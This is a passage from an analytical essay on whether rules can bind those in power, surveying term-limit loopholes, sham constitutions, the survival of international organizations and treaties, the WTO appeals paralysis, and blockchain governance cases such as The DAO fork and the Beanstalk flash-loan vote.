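*The Twice and Future President* (Mulholland, 2025) discusses loopholes in the US two-term limit after the Trump Organization began selling "Trump 2028" merchandise. The Twenty-Second Amendment says that nobody may be *elected* president more than twice. Some lawyers have argued that a former two-term president could therefore become vice president and return to the presidency if the president resigned. The Twelfth Amendment bars anyone ineligible to be president from the vice presidency, so the argument depends on whether a person who can't be elected president is ineligible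 to be president. No president has tested it, so the question remains open even though the rule looks clear.

A term limit that lets a president come back later may be easier to enforce. Dixon and Landau argue in *Constitutional End Games* (2020) that would-be authoritarians are more likely to accept a temporary exit, and that rivals can grow stronger during their absence. But a president may keep power after stepping down, as Vladimir Putin did. He left the presidency in 2008 as Russia's constitution required, ran the country as prime minister, and returned as president in 2012. In 2020 an amendment reset the count of his terms.

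### Constitutions that nobody applies

Rulers can also leave a constitution in force and disregard most of it, which takes less effort than evading its rules. The legal scholars David Law and Mila Versteeg call such texts sham constitutions. Law explained in I-CONnect's *Uganda at 50 and the Problem of Sham Constitutions* that they set out to measure how many countries fail to honour their constitutions, how badly and in what ways. North Korea is an extreme case. ConstitutionNet's *Constitutions…in Dictatorships?* (2014) points out that its constitution guarantees free speech, assembly and association.

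What governments do is harder to measure than what their constitutions promise. Law and Versteeg had to combine five sources of data, and they used rough indicators such as literacy to judge whether governments had kept promises on social rights. Still, the gap between promise and practice is wide for some rights. Versteeg told UVA Today, the University of Virginia's news site, that only 12.3% of the countries whose constitutions ban torture fully uphold the ban. A country can fail this strict standard without torturing people as a matter of policy.

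Listing more rights in a constitution doesn't seem to protect them better. Chilton and Versteeg (2025) found that new constitutions with many rights were followed by worse protection of rights than those with fewer. They also found that the public sees no downside to adding rights. That would make rights an easy way for leaders to win support for a constitution whose other clauses give them more power. Their case study is Russia's 1993 constitution, which combines a long list of rights with a very powerful presidency.

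Sham constitutions can also last a long time, because a ruler has little reason to replace a text that doesn't get in his way. The Soviet constitution of 1936 promised freedom of speech and of the press, and Stalin's Great Terror began within a year. That text stayed in force until 1977, more than twice as long as the average constitution. Elkins and colleagues accept that their definition favours formal status over practice in such cases. If they treated a constitution as ended when officials stopped applying it, many lifespans in their data would be shorter, and some constitutions would not count at all because officials never applied them.

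A constitution that is ignored at first can still take effect later, because people can appeal to its text. Mexico's constitution of 1917 promised far more than its governments delivered. Elkins and colleagues say that it did not match the country's politics until the 1940s, and that real political competition came only with amendments in the 1990s. People cannot appeal in the same way to a ruler's unwritten intentions.

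### Why regimes and constitutions are hard to compare

Half of all constitutions lasted 18 years or less, and the median autocratic regime that Geddes and colleagues studied lasted 14 years. The four-year gap doesn't show that fixed rules last longer than a ruler does.

The figure for regimes covers only dictatorships after the Second World War, while the figure for constitutions goes back to 1789 and includes those of rich, stable democracies. Counting only recent constitutions would lower their figure, since those adopted after the First World War lasted 12 years on average. The two groups also overlap. Versteeg and colleagues report that 93% of autocracies between 1946 and 2008 had constitutions, so many dictatorships are counted in one set of data while their constitutions are counted in the other.

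A constitution can also end while the regime carries on, or outlast several regimes. The Dominican Republic adopted 29 constitutions after 1844, mostly under authoritarian rule, so each did not last long even though the way of governing barely changed. Colombia changed regime several times under a single constitution. Across all countries, only about half of new constitutions came into force within three years of a shift towards or away from democracy.

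A fairer test would follow the same countries over the same years and ask how long particular rules, such as a term limit or a ban on torture, kept binding the people in power. Some preliminary evidence of this kind exists for term limits. In about three cases out of four, leaders who reached the limit made no serious attempt to stay, but many of them governed stable democracies where voters, courts and rival parties would have stopped them. Most of those who did try succeeded.

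## What happens to treaties and international institutions when power shifts

Treaties and the organizations that run them are the closest thing so far to a rule-based global order, since some of their rules bind almost every country and no ruler issues them. But a government that breaks a treaty has only other governments to fear, whereas a president who tries to outstay a term limit may face judges, voters and soldiers at home.

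Treaties and international institutions differ from a singleton because nobody above the states can enforce the rules, and a state that dislikes the rules can usually leave. Many international organizations also ended because of wars between their members, which a singleton would not have. But regions and factions inside a singleton would still gain and lose strength, and rules written to suit the strongest one would have to survive that one's decline.

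### Whether rules need a dominant state

The economist Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s went so deep because Britain could no longer steady the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. He thought some country had to keep buying other countries' goods, lend abroad when private lenders stopped, and supply cash to banks in a panic.

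In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), the political scientist Robert Gilpin applied a similar idea to whole international orders. He argued that the winner of a great war writes rules that suit it. Defending those rules becomes more expensive as other countries catch up, until they favour a state that can no longer uphold them. Another great war has usually decided who writes the next set. The view that order depends on one dominant state, or hegemon, became known as hegemonic stability theory.

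Suppose, using invented numbers, that keeping world trade open costs 10 a year and brings benefits of 40, divided among all countries according to the size of their economies. A country with 40% of the world economy gets 16, so it would pay the whole cost itself. If its share shrinks to 20%, it gets only 8 and would lose 2 a year by paying alone. The theory predicts that open trade will then lapse, although it is still worth four times what it costs.

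Duncan Snidal pointed out in 1985 that a small group could take over from the hegemon. Two countries with 20% each could pay 5 apiece, and each would come out 3 ahead. Each would do better by letting the other pay everything. Suppose a country that cheats gets 8 a year until the other notices and the arrangement ends. If noticing takes one year, paying is better for a country that values next year's result at more than 62.5% of this year's. If noticing takes three years, the threshold rises to about 85%, and fewer governments are that patient.

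In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane argued that international institutions can outlast the power that created them because they help members see who is following the rules and are easier to maintain than to replace. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) summarises his view that states will keep even a mediocre institution as long as the information it provides is worth more to them than the resources needed to maintain it. Giving a new problem to an existing body is usually easier than founding another.

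G. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) compares the settlements after the great wars. It argues that the winner of such a war has more power than it is likely to have later. The winner can take what it wants at once, or accept limits on itself in exchange for rules that others will still follow when it is weaker. Weaker states fear that the winner will dominate or abandon them, so they agree only if the rules bind the winner too.

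In Roland's (2003) review, Ikenberry distinguished this "constitutional" order from orders based on a balance of power or one state's dominance. He thought democracies were best at making the bargain because other governments can watch and influence their decisions. His main example was the order the United States built after 1945, which kept its institutions and added new ones after the Soviet Union collapsed.

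In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller praised Ikenberry's *After Victory* but doubted that institutions such as NATO bind a great power. The state that most needs restraint is also the one best able to ignore it. The evidence for Ikenberry's claim is also thin, since he had only four settlements to compare (1815, 1919, 1945 and the end of the Cold War). His best example was the post-1945 order, but the United States was the strongest country throughout, so Gilpin's theory explained the order's survival equally well. A real test was possible only once the United States turned against its own institutions. By 2019, in *Reflections on After Victory*, Ikenberry was considering his argument in light of the Iraq War and the rise of China.

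### How often international organizations die

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni traced 561 organizations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist, at an average age of 23. That average excludes the 343 that still existed, so it is not a life expectancy. Many of the defunct organizations passed on their work: 61 had a formal successor, as the League of Nations had in the United Nations, and 40 merged with another body. Members dissolved 58, another 48 became inactive, and four reached the end of a fixed term. These 110, about a fifth of all the organizations founded, ended without a formal successor or a merger.

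In the 1940s, 29% of existing organizations ceased to exist, compared with 5% in the 1980s and 18% in the 1990s. The rates for the 1940s and 1980s are roughly 3.4% and 0.5% a year, which, if sustained, would give half-lives of 20 and 130 years.

Power shifts affected some kinds of organizations more than others. *What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020) compared technical bodies, such as those that set standards for post or weights, with all other organizations.

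| Period | Technical bodies that died | Other bodies that died |
|---|---|---|
| 1914–1923 | 11% | 46% |
| 1929–1938 | 29% | 24% |
| 1939–1949 | 16% | 38% |
| 1968–1978 | 6% | 12% |
| 1989–1998 | 9% | 18% |

Technical rules seldom change which countries are strong, and every country that has built its equipment around them loses by dropping them. Fourteen international organizations founded before 1914 survived both world wars and still operate, including the International Telecommunication Union, founded in 1865. Security and trade bodies have no such record. A global order would have to settle who may use force and who owns what, and international rules on those subjects have been the least durable.

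An organization's risk of dying was highest in its first three decades and levelled off at around fifty years. This looks like the falling risk that a very long-lived order would need, but, as with constitutions, the weakest organizations may simply have died first. Organizations with more members also had a lower risk, perhaps partly because successful ones attract members. Stronger central powers to monitor, judge and enforce did not clearly help. Among organizations that existed in 1939, those that died in the next ten years had slightly more of these powers than those that survived.

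Two river commissions had strong powers, but only the one for the Rhine still exists. The lower Danube commission, founded in 1856, had its own ships, police and courts, and could make binding rules without asking its members. When war nearly bankrupted it in 1866, it borrowed against its tolls. Germany stopped cooperating with the river commissions in 1936 and declared the Danube one dissolved in 1940. After the Second World War, the Soviet Union controlled nearly all the votes of the countries along the Danube and refused to restore the old regime. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni attributes the difference to geography, since the Western Allies held the Rhine.

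*The Death of Major International Organizations* finds only 21 cases of a major organization dying since 1815, a much lower rate than for minor ones. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, by Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, finds that the risk of death rises with the share of members that leave, but that organizations tended to survive the departure of a regional hegemon. Many of those hegemons came back, often after reforms. This evidence favours Keohane over Gilpin, though hegemons may choose to leave bodies they know will survive.

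An organization can also survive while doing little of its work. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, judged that about 52% of international economic organizations since 1950 were working, 10% were dead and 38% were "zombies", which keep an office and hold some meetings but make little progress on their goals. Zombies were therefore about two in five of the organizations that still existed. The Arab Maghreb Union, founded in 1988 to integrate North African economies, did not meet in full for 18 years. Gray explains the differences mainly by whether an organization can attract good staff and let them make decisions.

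### How often states leave treaties

States rarely withdraw formally from treaties. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. Only 191 of 5,416 treaties (3.5%) had ever lost a member through withdrawal. In recent decades, withdrawals in a typical year came to less than 0.2% of all ratifications on record. *Damaged Relations* (Schmidt) found even fewer, 572 against 74,255 ratifications up to 2010, probably largely because it counted only cases where one state left while the others stayed bound.

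These rates are far lower than those for constitutions, but they are weak evidence of whether states comply. A state can break a treaty without leaving it, and many treaties require only what their members were already doing.

Most treaties let members leave after giving notice. Helfer argues that such clauses lead more states to join and to promise more, because they can leave if things go badly. If leaving is too easy, members quit whenever the rules become inconvenient, and their partners stop investing in the arrangement. If it is too hard, states may refuse to join, or join and then break the rules when compliance becomes more burdensome. The United Nations Charter has no exit clause, partly because Germany, Italy and Japan had left the League of Nations and escaped even its mild sanctions.

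A singleton could not allow exit, so the pressure that now leads states to withdraw from treaties would lead instead to breach, reinterpretation or attempts to take control. That pressure may be greatest where the rules are best designed. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, a University of Washington thesis, finds that states are more likely to leave treaties that are precise and that delegate power to an outside body. Precise rules help people resist a ruler in Weingast's game, but they also give a discontented state less room to stay in a treaty and bend its terms.

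Schmidt's main finding is that in the seven years after a state withdrew from a treaty, the other members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with it. This penalty is small, and countries outside the treaty, which the withdrawal did not directly affect, did not react. Weingast's bystanders likewise do not react unless something makes them fear that they will be next.

### How the WTO's appeal court stopped working

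The World Trade Organization (WTO) opened in 1995 with an unusually strong system for settling disputes. A panel hears each complaint, and its ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The losing side can first appeal to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats and needs three judges for each case. The panel's ruling has no force while an appeal is pending.

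Under these rules, a country could not block a ruling on its own, but it could block the appointment of a judge, because appointments needed everyone's consent. Judges served four-year terms, renewable once. If countries did not agree on replacements, the seats would become vacant as those terms expired.

The United States complained that the WTO's appeals judges were going beyond what members had negotiated, including in cases about cotton subsidies and export credit. In 2016 it refused a second term to one judge whose rulings it disliked, and RFD News' *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement* dates its refusal of all new appointments to 2017. As terms ran out, the number of judges fell to three, and two of those left on 10 December 2019. The one who remained could not hear a case alone.

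From then on, a country that lost before a panel could appeal to a court with no judges, leaving both the appeal and the ruling pending indefinitely. The text of the dispute rules had not changed. Lester says in *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis* that losing governments have appealed most panel reports "into the void" in this way. The European Union told members in May 2026 that guaranteed binding settlement ended on 11 December 2019 (EEAS, *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting*, 2026).

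The United States has kept blocking appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body under successive presidents. Howse's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* notes that the Biden administration did not reverse the policy. On 24 February 2026 the United States blocked a proposal from 130 members to start filling the seats, for the 95th time. At the same meeting it appealed a ruling on its own tax credits to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case (Kanth 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). In April it repeated that other members had not addressed its concerns (USTR 2026, *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting*). It blocked the selection process for the 100th time on 25 September (McLoone 2026, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*).

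This was a loophole in the appointment rule, and the United States said it was responding to an earlier failure, the judges' reinterpretation of the treaties. Because decisions required unanimity, the treaties were nearly impossible to amend, but one member could close the court by blocking appointments. Barbera and Jackson's model, in which unanimity protects a rule, doesn't include judges whose terms expire. A clause keeping each judge in office until a successor was appointed would have prevented the collapse, but the United States had also objected to judges finishing cases after their terms ended.

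Other members have rebuilt part of the system. The WTO's rules allow two countries to settle a dispute by arbitration, and in 2020 a group including China, Brazil and the European Union used this to set up a substitute for appeals among themselves, known as the MPIA. When the WTO published *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*, the arrangement had 61 members and had resolved two appeals. Members promise not to take disputes with one another to the WTO's Appellate Body, which can no longer hear them. The United States has not joined.

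Governments also still bring complaints. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports 55 new cases between the court's closure and October 2026, or about eight a year. Members had brought nearly 600 in the previous 25 years, or about 24 a year. In November 2026 members considered Brazil's request for a panel on new American duties, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). If Brazil wins, there will be no court to hear an appeal from the United States.

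### Withdrawals in 2025 and 2026

States have also been leaving openly. The table gives the official act behind each withdrawal and the date it took or takes effect.

| State | What it left | Official act | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Ban on cluster munitions | Notice to the UN, 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Ban on anti-personnel mines | Notices to the UN, 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
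| Finland | Ban on anti-personnel mines | Notice to the UN, 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| United States | World Health Organization (WHO) | Executive Order 14155, 20 January 2025 | 22 January 2026 |
| United States | Paris Agreement on climate | Notice to the UN, 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |
| Poland | Ban on anti-personnel mines | Notice to the UN, 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |
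| United States | UNESCO | State Department statement, 22 July 2025 | 31 December 2026 |

In a memorandum of 7 January 2026, President Trump also told his government to leave 66 international bodies, including the UN climate convention under which the Paris Agreement was adopted. American withdrawals are not new. The *ExitUS Dataset* lists more than 160 occasions since 1945 when the United States withdrew its support from an agreement or organization. It left UNESCO in 1984, for example, and returned in 2003.

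New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 without either country having withdrawn. Its text allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two countries used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

The countries leaving the mine ban all border Russia or its ally Belarus, and they decided to leave after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They followed the procedure, which requires six months' notice and a full explanation. Ukraine could not leave this way, because under the treaty a withdrawal by a country at war takes effect only when the war ends. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, though the text has no provision for suspension. This case fits Helfer's warning about exits that are too hard.

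The American withdrawals fit none of the theories neatly. Gilpin expected a rising challenger to attack the old rules, but the United States had written many of them and was leaving while still the strongest state. Ikenberry expected a leading democracy to value the limits it had accepted. Keohane's theory fits best so far. In May 2025, after the United States had given notice, the WHO's members raised their dues by a fifth and adopted an agreement on pandemics. But the organization also had to cut its budget sharply, and it is too early to tell whether it will recover or become one of Gray's zombies.

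### Two theories of a future world order

The political scientist Alexander Wendt argues in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003) that this instability will end in a world state, an authority with a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence. In his account, people and states want others to recognise them as equals, and they fight when others refuse. As weapons become more destructive, governments have more reason to grant that recognition instead of fighting.

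Wendt expects states to accept one another's sovereignty, then settle disputes without war, then defend one another against attack, and finally give up the right to decide alone when to use force. At each earlier stage, somebody still lacks recognition and has a reason to fight. A world state that recognised everyone would remove that reason, so it would be stable. If it broke up, the same pressures would rebuild it. He guesses the process would take one or two centuries.

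Vaughn Shannon replied in 2005 that Wendt's argument leaves out choice, because leaders can prefer domination to equal recognition and keep preferring it. The objection is strongest after the world state has formed. Wendt thinks a despotic world state would fall because the people it excluded would resist. But, as in Weingast's game, their resistance would matter only if the rulers needed them.

Daniel Deudney, another political scientist, argues in *Bounding Power* (2007) that people need protection both from armed rivals and from an all-powerful government. He thinks restraint now has to be worldwide because nuclear weapons put everyone within range of everyone else. But a world government with sole control of the weapons would, in his view, be as dangerous as the rivals it replaced. He proposes instead that states bind one another through arms control, so that none can use nuclear weapons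 quickly or alone. He calls an order of mutual restraint a "negarchy", to distinguish it from both anarchy and hierarchy. If a negarchy could fend off every threat, it would be a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense, close to the pure rule-based form.

Deudney's model is the early United States, where the states kept their own militias and the federal government had only a small army. The main objection to his theory is that this system lasted 72 years under the Constitution and then ended in a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people. The government that won was much more centralized. The Constitution did not say whether a state could leave. The war settled the question four years before the Supreme Court ruled, in 1869, that states could not.

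## Blockchains as a test of rules enforced by software

Constitutions and treaties need judges, officials and governments to apply them, and any of these can refuse. On a blockchain, software applies the rules. A blockchain is a shared record, usually of who owns how much of a digital currency, and thousands of computers may each keep a full copy.

New entries arrive in batches called blocks. Each computer checks every block against the rules in its software and discards any block that breaks one. In Bitcoin, the oldest blockchain, miners compete to add the next block using computing power, and the winner may currently pay itself 3.125 new bitcoins plus fees. If a miner claims four new bitcoins, the other computers discard its block and it has wasted the electricity, so nobody has to catch or punish it. Many newer blockchains replace miners with validators, who put up a deposit for the right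 to add blocks.

To change a rule, somebody writes new software, and the owner of each computer decides whether to install it. In a hard fork, the new software accepts blocks that the old software rejects. If everyone installs it, the rule changes, but if only some do, the record splits into two that share the same history up to the change. A soft fork only tightens the rules, so computers with the old software can still follow the same record as the others once most miners enforce the change.

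Blockchains are the closest working example of a protocol that enforces itself. Like the self-enforcing moral code in Bostrom's account of a singleton, a blockchain gives outsiders a reason to join, since anyone who runs different rules ends up with coins that nobody else accepts. The rules also bind the developers who wrote them, unless other users install the developers' next version.

### The DAO

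Ethereum, which launched in 2015, lets people store programs called smart contracts on a blockchain. These programs can hold money and pay it out when certain conditions are met. *Experiments in Algorithmic Governance* (DuPont, 2017) traces the history of the most famous one, The DAO (short for decentralized autonomous organization). It was an investment fund with no managers, written in about 900 lines of code. Investors bought tokens with ether, Ethereum's currency, and voted on which projects to fund. By the end of May 2016 the fund held almost 12 million ether (about 14% of the total supply), worth about $250 million.

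An investor who disliked the fund's choices could "split" from it and take a share of the ether into a new fund. The code paid the investor before reducing the recorded balance. If the balance was 10, the contract sent 10 ether to the investor's own program, which could then request another split. The recorded balance was still 10, so the contract paid another 10, and so on.

Programmers found this type of flaw in early June, and Slock.it, the company behind the code, wrote a fix. But the contract could not change until token holders approved the new version, after a proposed two-week review. On 17 June somebody used the flaw to take about 3.7 million ether, nearly a third of the fund. The approval procedure that protected investors from sudden rule changes had also delayed the fix.

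The fund's rules gave Ethereum's developers time to respond. On the day of the attack, Ethereum's inventor, Vitalik Buterin, told users in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* (2016) that the attacker could not withdraw the ether for about 27 days. He was also one of The DAO's twelve "curators", well-known figures who lent the fund their names.

An open letter, supposedly from the attacker, claimed the ether as a rightful reward for using a feature of the contract. The attacker's defenders repeated the slogan "code is law". They argued that if the code was the whole agreement, anything it allowed was legitimate, and taking the ether back would be the real theft. Their opponents replied that no investor had meant to agree to this. The attacker had used a clear loophole, because the conduct complied exactly with the code and there was no judge to interpret it.

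Developers first proposed a soft fork that would freeze the ether. The Ethereum Foundation (2016), the non-profit that supports Ethereum's development, released software that let miners choose whether to adopt it. Researchers then found that the freeze would let attackers clog the network at almost no cost, so the developers dropped it, which left a hard fork as the remaining option.

Wilcke (2016) explained in *To fork or not to fork*, a post on the Foundation's blog, that neither the Foundation nor any other single body could decide whether to fork. An informal online poll, in which each ether counted as one vote, would determine whether the Foundation's software adopted the fork by default. *Initial Crypto-asset Offerings (ICOs), tokenization and corporate governance* (2019) reports that 87.28% voted for the fork. Turnout was low. An unsigned article on OpenSea, a trading site, counts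 3.96 million ether in favour and 0.57 million against, which together would be about one-twentieth of all ether.

The fork took effect on 20 July. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) described it as an "irregular state change" that moved about 12 million ether into a contract from which investors could reclaim their money. This covered the stolen ether and the ether that friendly programmers had moved out of the attacker's reach. The theft stayed on the record, although Fortune (2016) called the fork a full rollback. The new software moved the money once, in a way that the ordinary rules did not permit.

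About 85% of miners were on the new chain that day. Others kept running the old chain, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker still held the ether. In a "declaration of independence", its supporters promised to continue the original blockchain free from censorship and third-party interference. In September 2016, Fortune valued all the coins on that chain at $119 million and put the attacker's share at about 5%.

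### Who had the last word

The people running the code replaced it, so the code did not determine the final outcome. The Foundation could not order anyone to install the new version, but it had written the software and chosen the poll, and the poll's result determined what happened to users who did nothing. A few days after the fork, Buterin (2016) announced in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that the Foundation would devote its resources to the new chain.

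Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer, had warned in *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote* that developers can't force anyone to run their software but can strongly influence the choice when users have no good way to coordinate. Critics quoted by Fortune also complained that some influential supporters of the fork had money in The DAO.

Most miners, exchanges and users treated the new chain as the real Ethereum, and that settled the matter. H. L. A. Hart had argued that a legal system similarly rests on shared acceptance by the people who apply its rules. The software made cheating harder but did not replace that acceptance. It also made dissent much easier, because the minority could keep the old rules by doing nothing.

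Ethereum Classic has kept its original history for ten years, but it has been less secure than the larger chain. Its supporters had refused to let a majority change one entry, but anyone who controlled most of the chain's computing power could still rewrite recent blocks. In August 2020 attackers rented that much power for a few hours and rewrote thousands of blocks so that they could spend the same coins twice.

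Ethereum's users have not repeated the rescue. In 2017 a user accidentally disabled a contract that many digital wallets relied on, locking up about 514,000 ether, and most votes in a poll the following year were against restoring it. About three years after the fork, The Defiant reported that 63% of nearly 14,600 people who answered an online poll thought a rescue like The DAO's was never acceptable.

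Another theft tested this in February 2025, when hackers took about 400,000 ether, worth $1.5 billion, from the exchange Bybit. Some people called for a reversal, but Ethereum's developers dismissed the idea. The loss was far larger in dollars than The DAO's, but it was only about 0.3% of all ether, compared with 4% for The DAO. The thieves also began moving the ether immediately, so no fork could have recovered it without disrupting many unrelated transactions. Users may have become more committed to the rule since 2016, but this case can't show that, because breaking the rule would have been much harder than it was then.

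### Borrowed votes

The DAO's attacker found a flaw in the code. In April 2022, another attacker won a vote and so took control of Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital currency meant to stay worth one dollar.

Holders of Beanstalk's voting rights could pass an emergency proposal with a two-thirds majority once it had been public for a day. The attacker submitted a proposal to transfer the project's funds to himself and waited. He then took out flash loans of about $1 billion. A flash loan must be repaid within the same transaction. If it isn't, the software cancels the whole transaction, including the loan, so the lender needs no security and doesn't need to know who the borrower is.

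In one transaction, the attacker deposited the borrowed money with Beanstalk, received more than two-thirds of the votes, passed his proposal, emptied the treasury and repaid the lenders. The project lost about $182 million, and he kept less than half of it after repaying the loans. Every step followed Beanstalk's rules, which treated a deposit as evidence of a stake in the project's future, even though he held his for only a few seconds.

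Other projects avoid this by counting only votes that people held before voting began, but buyers can still accumulate votes in advance. In July 2024 a group that had accumulated tokens in Compound, a lending system, narrowly passed a proposal to put about $24 million of Compound's tokens into a fund the group controlled. After an outcry, the group gave up the money in return for a plan to share revenue with token holders. *On Fairness Concerns in the Blockchain Ecosystem* (2024) found that turnout in Compound's votes averaged 33.25%. At that level, anyone who obtains slightly more than another third of the votes can outvote everyone who usually takes part.

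Beanstalk's team shut the system down after the theft. When it restarted that August, a committee of key-holders was responsible for carrying out the voters' decisions. The project had moved some way back from fixed rules towards control by people in order to survive.

### How often operators step in

Many blockchain projects have people with the power to stop the software. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, collected 705 thefts and failures between 2016 and 2026 and judged that emergency action could have helped in 601 of them. Somebody took such action in 130 of those 601 cases, or about 22%. The 130 cases account for $7.5 billion of the $9.6 billion lost in the 601, so operators tended to step in when the sums were large.

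The 22% includes pauses of a single application as well as halts of a whole blockchain, and it depends on the researchers' judgment about which cases were eligible, so it doesn't measure how often the operators of a blockchain overrode its basic rules. In 52 cases that Elem and Talmon checked more closely, a small group of key-holders acted in 38, a committee with delegated powers in nine, and a community through a vote or a fork in five. Key-holders typically contained the damage in about half an hour, while community decisions took days or weeks. Any order that relies on votes in an emergency has the same difficulty acting quickly.

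For *Blockchain Freezing Exposed* (2025), Bybit's security team examined the code of 166 blockchains and found that 16 could freeze a user's money and another 19 could with small changes. Most had not mentioned this power in their public documents. VeChain, one of the 16, objected that its validators were enforcing a list of blocked addresses that its community had voted for in 2019 after a theft, and that no single key could freeze accounts. Such a vote affects who holds the power, but either way it is possible that an account follows every ordinary rule and nobody will process its payments.

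Operators used these powers several times in 2025. In November a flaw in Balancer, an exchange that runs on several blockchains, led to two of the cases below.

| Blockchain | What happened | Response | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sui, May | Thieves took about $220 million from the exchange Cetus | Froze $162 million, then changed the software to recover it | Validators, then a vote with 90.9% of stake in favour |
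| Sonic, November | Thieves exploited Balancer | Froze the suspects' accounts within two hours | The company behind Sonic |
| Gnosis, November and December | Thieves exploited Balancer | Froze funds, then recovered $9.4 million by a hard fork | A board and validators, then the community |
| Flow, December | An attacker created counterfeit tokens and extracted $3.9 million | Halted the chain, restricted 1,060 accounts and destroyed the counterfeits | Validators and a council |

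Sui's software had included the freezing power since April 2023, but Bybit reports that the public learned of it only when validators used it. Aptos, a blockchain with the same origins, added a similar power six weeks after the theft.

Sonic's freeze also had a loophole. It stopped the frozen accounts from sending money, but their owner could still sign permission for another account to collect it, and 78.5% of the money escaped.

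The Balancer theft also showed the disadvantage of giving up such powers. Balancer's designers had let the team pause each pool of money only for a limited period after its launch, so that users would eventually have to trust only the code. The team stopped the theft in pools still within that period, but nobody could stop it in the others. StakeWise, another project affected by the theft, recovered $20.7 million by destroying the thief's tokens and issuing new ones, then called a vote on renouncing the power it had just used.

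### Bitcoin's exceptions

Bitcoin's users have reversed part of its record only twice. In August 2010 somebody exploited an arithmetic error to create 184 billion bitcoins in a system designed never to have more than 21 million. Bitcoin's anonymous inventor released corrected software within hours, miners adopted it, and their chain overtook the faulty one, erasing about fifty blocks. In March 2013 a new version of the software accepted a block that the older version rejected, accidentally splitting the record. Developers persuaded the largest groups of miners to go back to the older version, and the network abandoned the other branch.

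Neither change returned stolen money. When Mt. Gox, once the largest Bitcoin exchange, collapsed in 2014 with about 650,000 bitcoins missing, Bitcoin's users did not fork to restore them. But in 2010 the code as written had allowed the 184 billion coins to be created, and no one with influence defended them on the ground that code is law. When the code conflicted badly enough with its purpose, even Bitcoin's users chose the purpose. They could do so quickly because the currency was worth very little and everyone agreed on the purpose.

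Bitcoin has fewer emergencies partly because its rules do much less than Ethereum's. According to Bybit's researchers, it also has no company in charge, unlike chains such as BNB and Sui. Even its miners can't change the rules alone. In May 2017, companies and miners with more than 80% of Bitcoin's computing power agreed to double the size of its blocks. Many users and developers refused to accept the change, and the sponsors called it off that November.

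The same need for broad agreement could delay an urgent repair. Bitcoin's users may have to replace its digital signatures before quantum computers can forge them. They would first have to agree on how to do it, including how to treat coins whose owners have died or lost their keys.

### What a proof can establish

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification on every possible input, whereas testing checks only some inputs. On the day of The DAO attack, Buterin listed formal verification among the tools that Ethereum should help pay for. It can remove whole classes of mistakes, but people still have to judge whether the specification matches what they wanted.

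Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. The designer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input, and a proof that the program meets the specification would not reveal the omission.

Checking The DAO's code against a specification that nobody may withdraw more than their share would have exposed the flaw. But a specification that each split must pay out the investor's recorded balance would not have, because each of the attacker's withdrawals did that. Verifying Beanstalk's voting rules would have confirmed that a proposal passed only with two-thirds of the votes, as the attacker's did. To find that flaw, the designers would have needed to think of borrowed votes, and then they could have fixed the rule.

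Some newer systems enforce a specification while the program runs. Elem and Talmon describe one, the Credible Layer, in which a project writes conditions such as "a healthy account cannot become liquidatable in a single transaction" ("liquidatable" means open to a forced sale of its assets). The network drops any transaction that would break a condition. They say this method has zero false alarms by construction. That holds only if a false alarm means blocking a transaction that didn't break the condition, since a badly chosen condition would block honest users every time they broke it. The operator who sets the order of transactions also controls whether the network enforces the conditions.

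A proof also relies on assumptions about things outside the program, including who holds the keys. In October 2024 thieves took about $50 million from the lending project Radiant Capital after compromising the devices on which its developers approved transactions. Even a perfectly verified contract would not have prevented the theft, because the thieves' transactions had the required approvals.

Proofs are therefore more useful against drift in enforcement than against loopholes that the drafters didn't foresee.

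### Exit, states and courts

Blockchains govern very little. The software can reject a payment, but it can't evict a tenant or disarm a soldier, so people or machines would still have to enforce rules about land and weapons. Blockchains are also too new to show much about how long such rules last. Bitcoin, which began in January 2009, has run for 17 years, about the average life of a national constitution.

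People who dislike a blockchain's rules can leave, which limits how badly its rulers can behave. *Mapping Partisan Fault Lines Within DAOs* (2026) describes a formal way to leave Nouns, a project whose members buy tokens at a daily auction and vote on how to spend the proceeds. After a dispute about spending, the holders of 472 tokens left and took a proportional share of the treasury. The new group didn't rebuild a working community, and its rules let members cash out. Two more groups have split off since.

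The ability to leave also protects blockchains from governments. When China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, the network lost about half its computing power but recovered it within months, because miners moved their machines abroad or others replaced them. Under a singleton, the miners and the Nouns dissenters would have nowhere to go.

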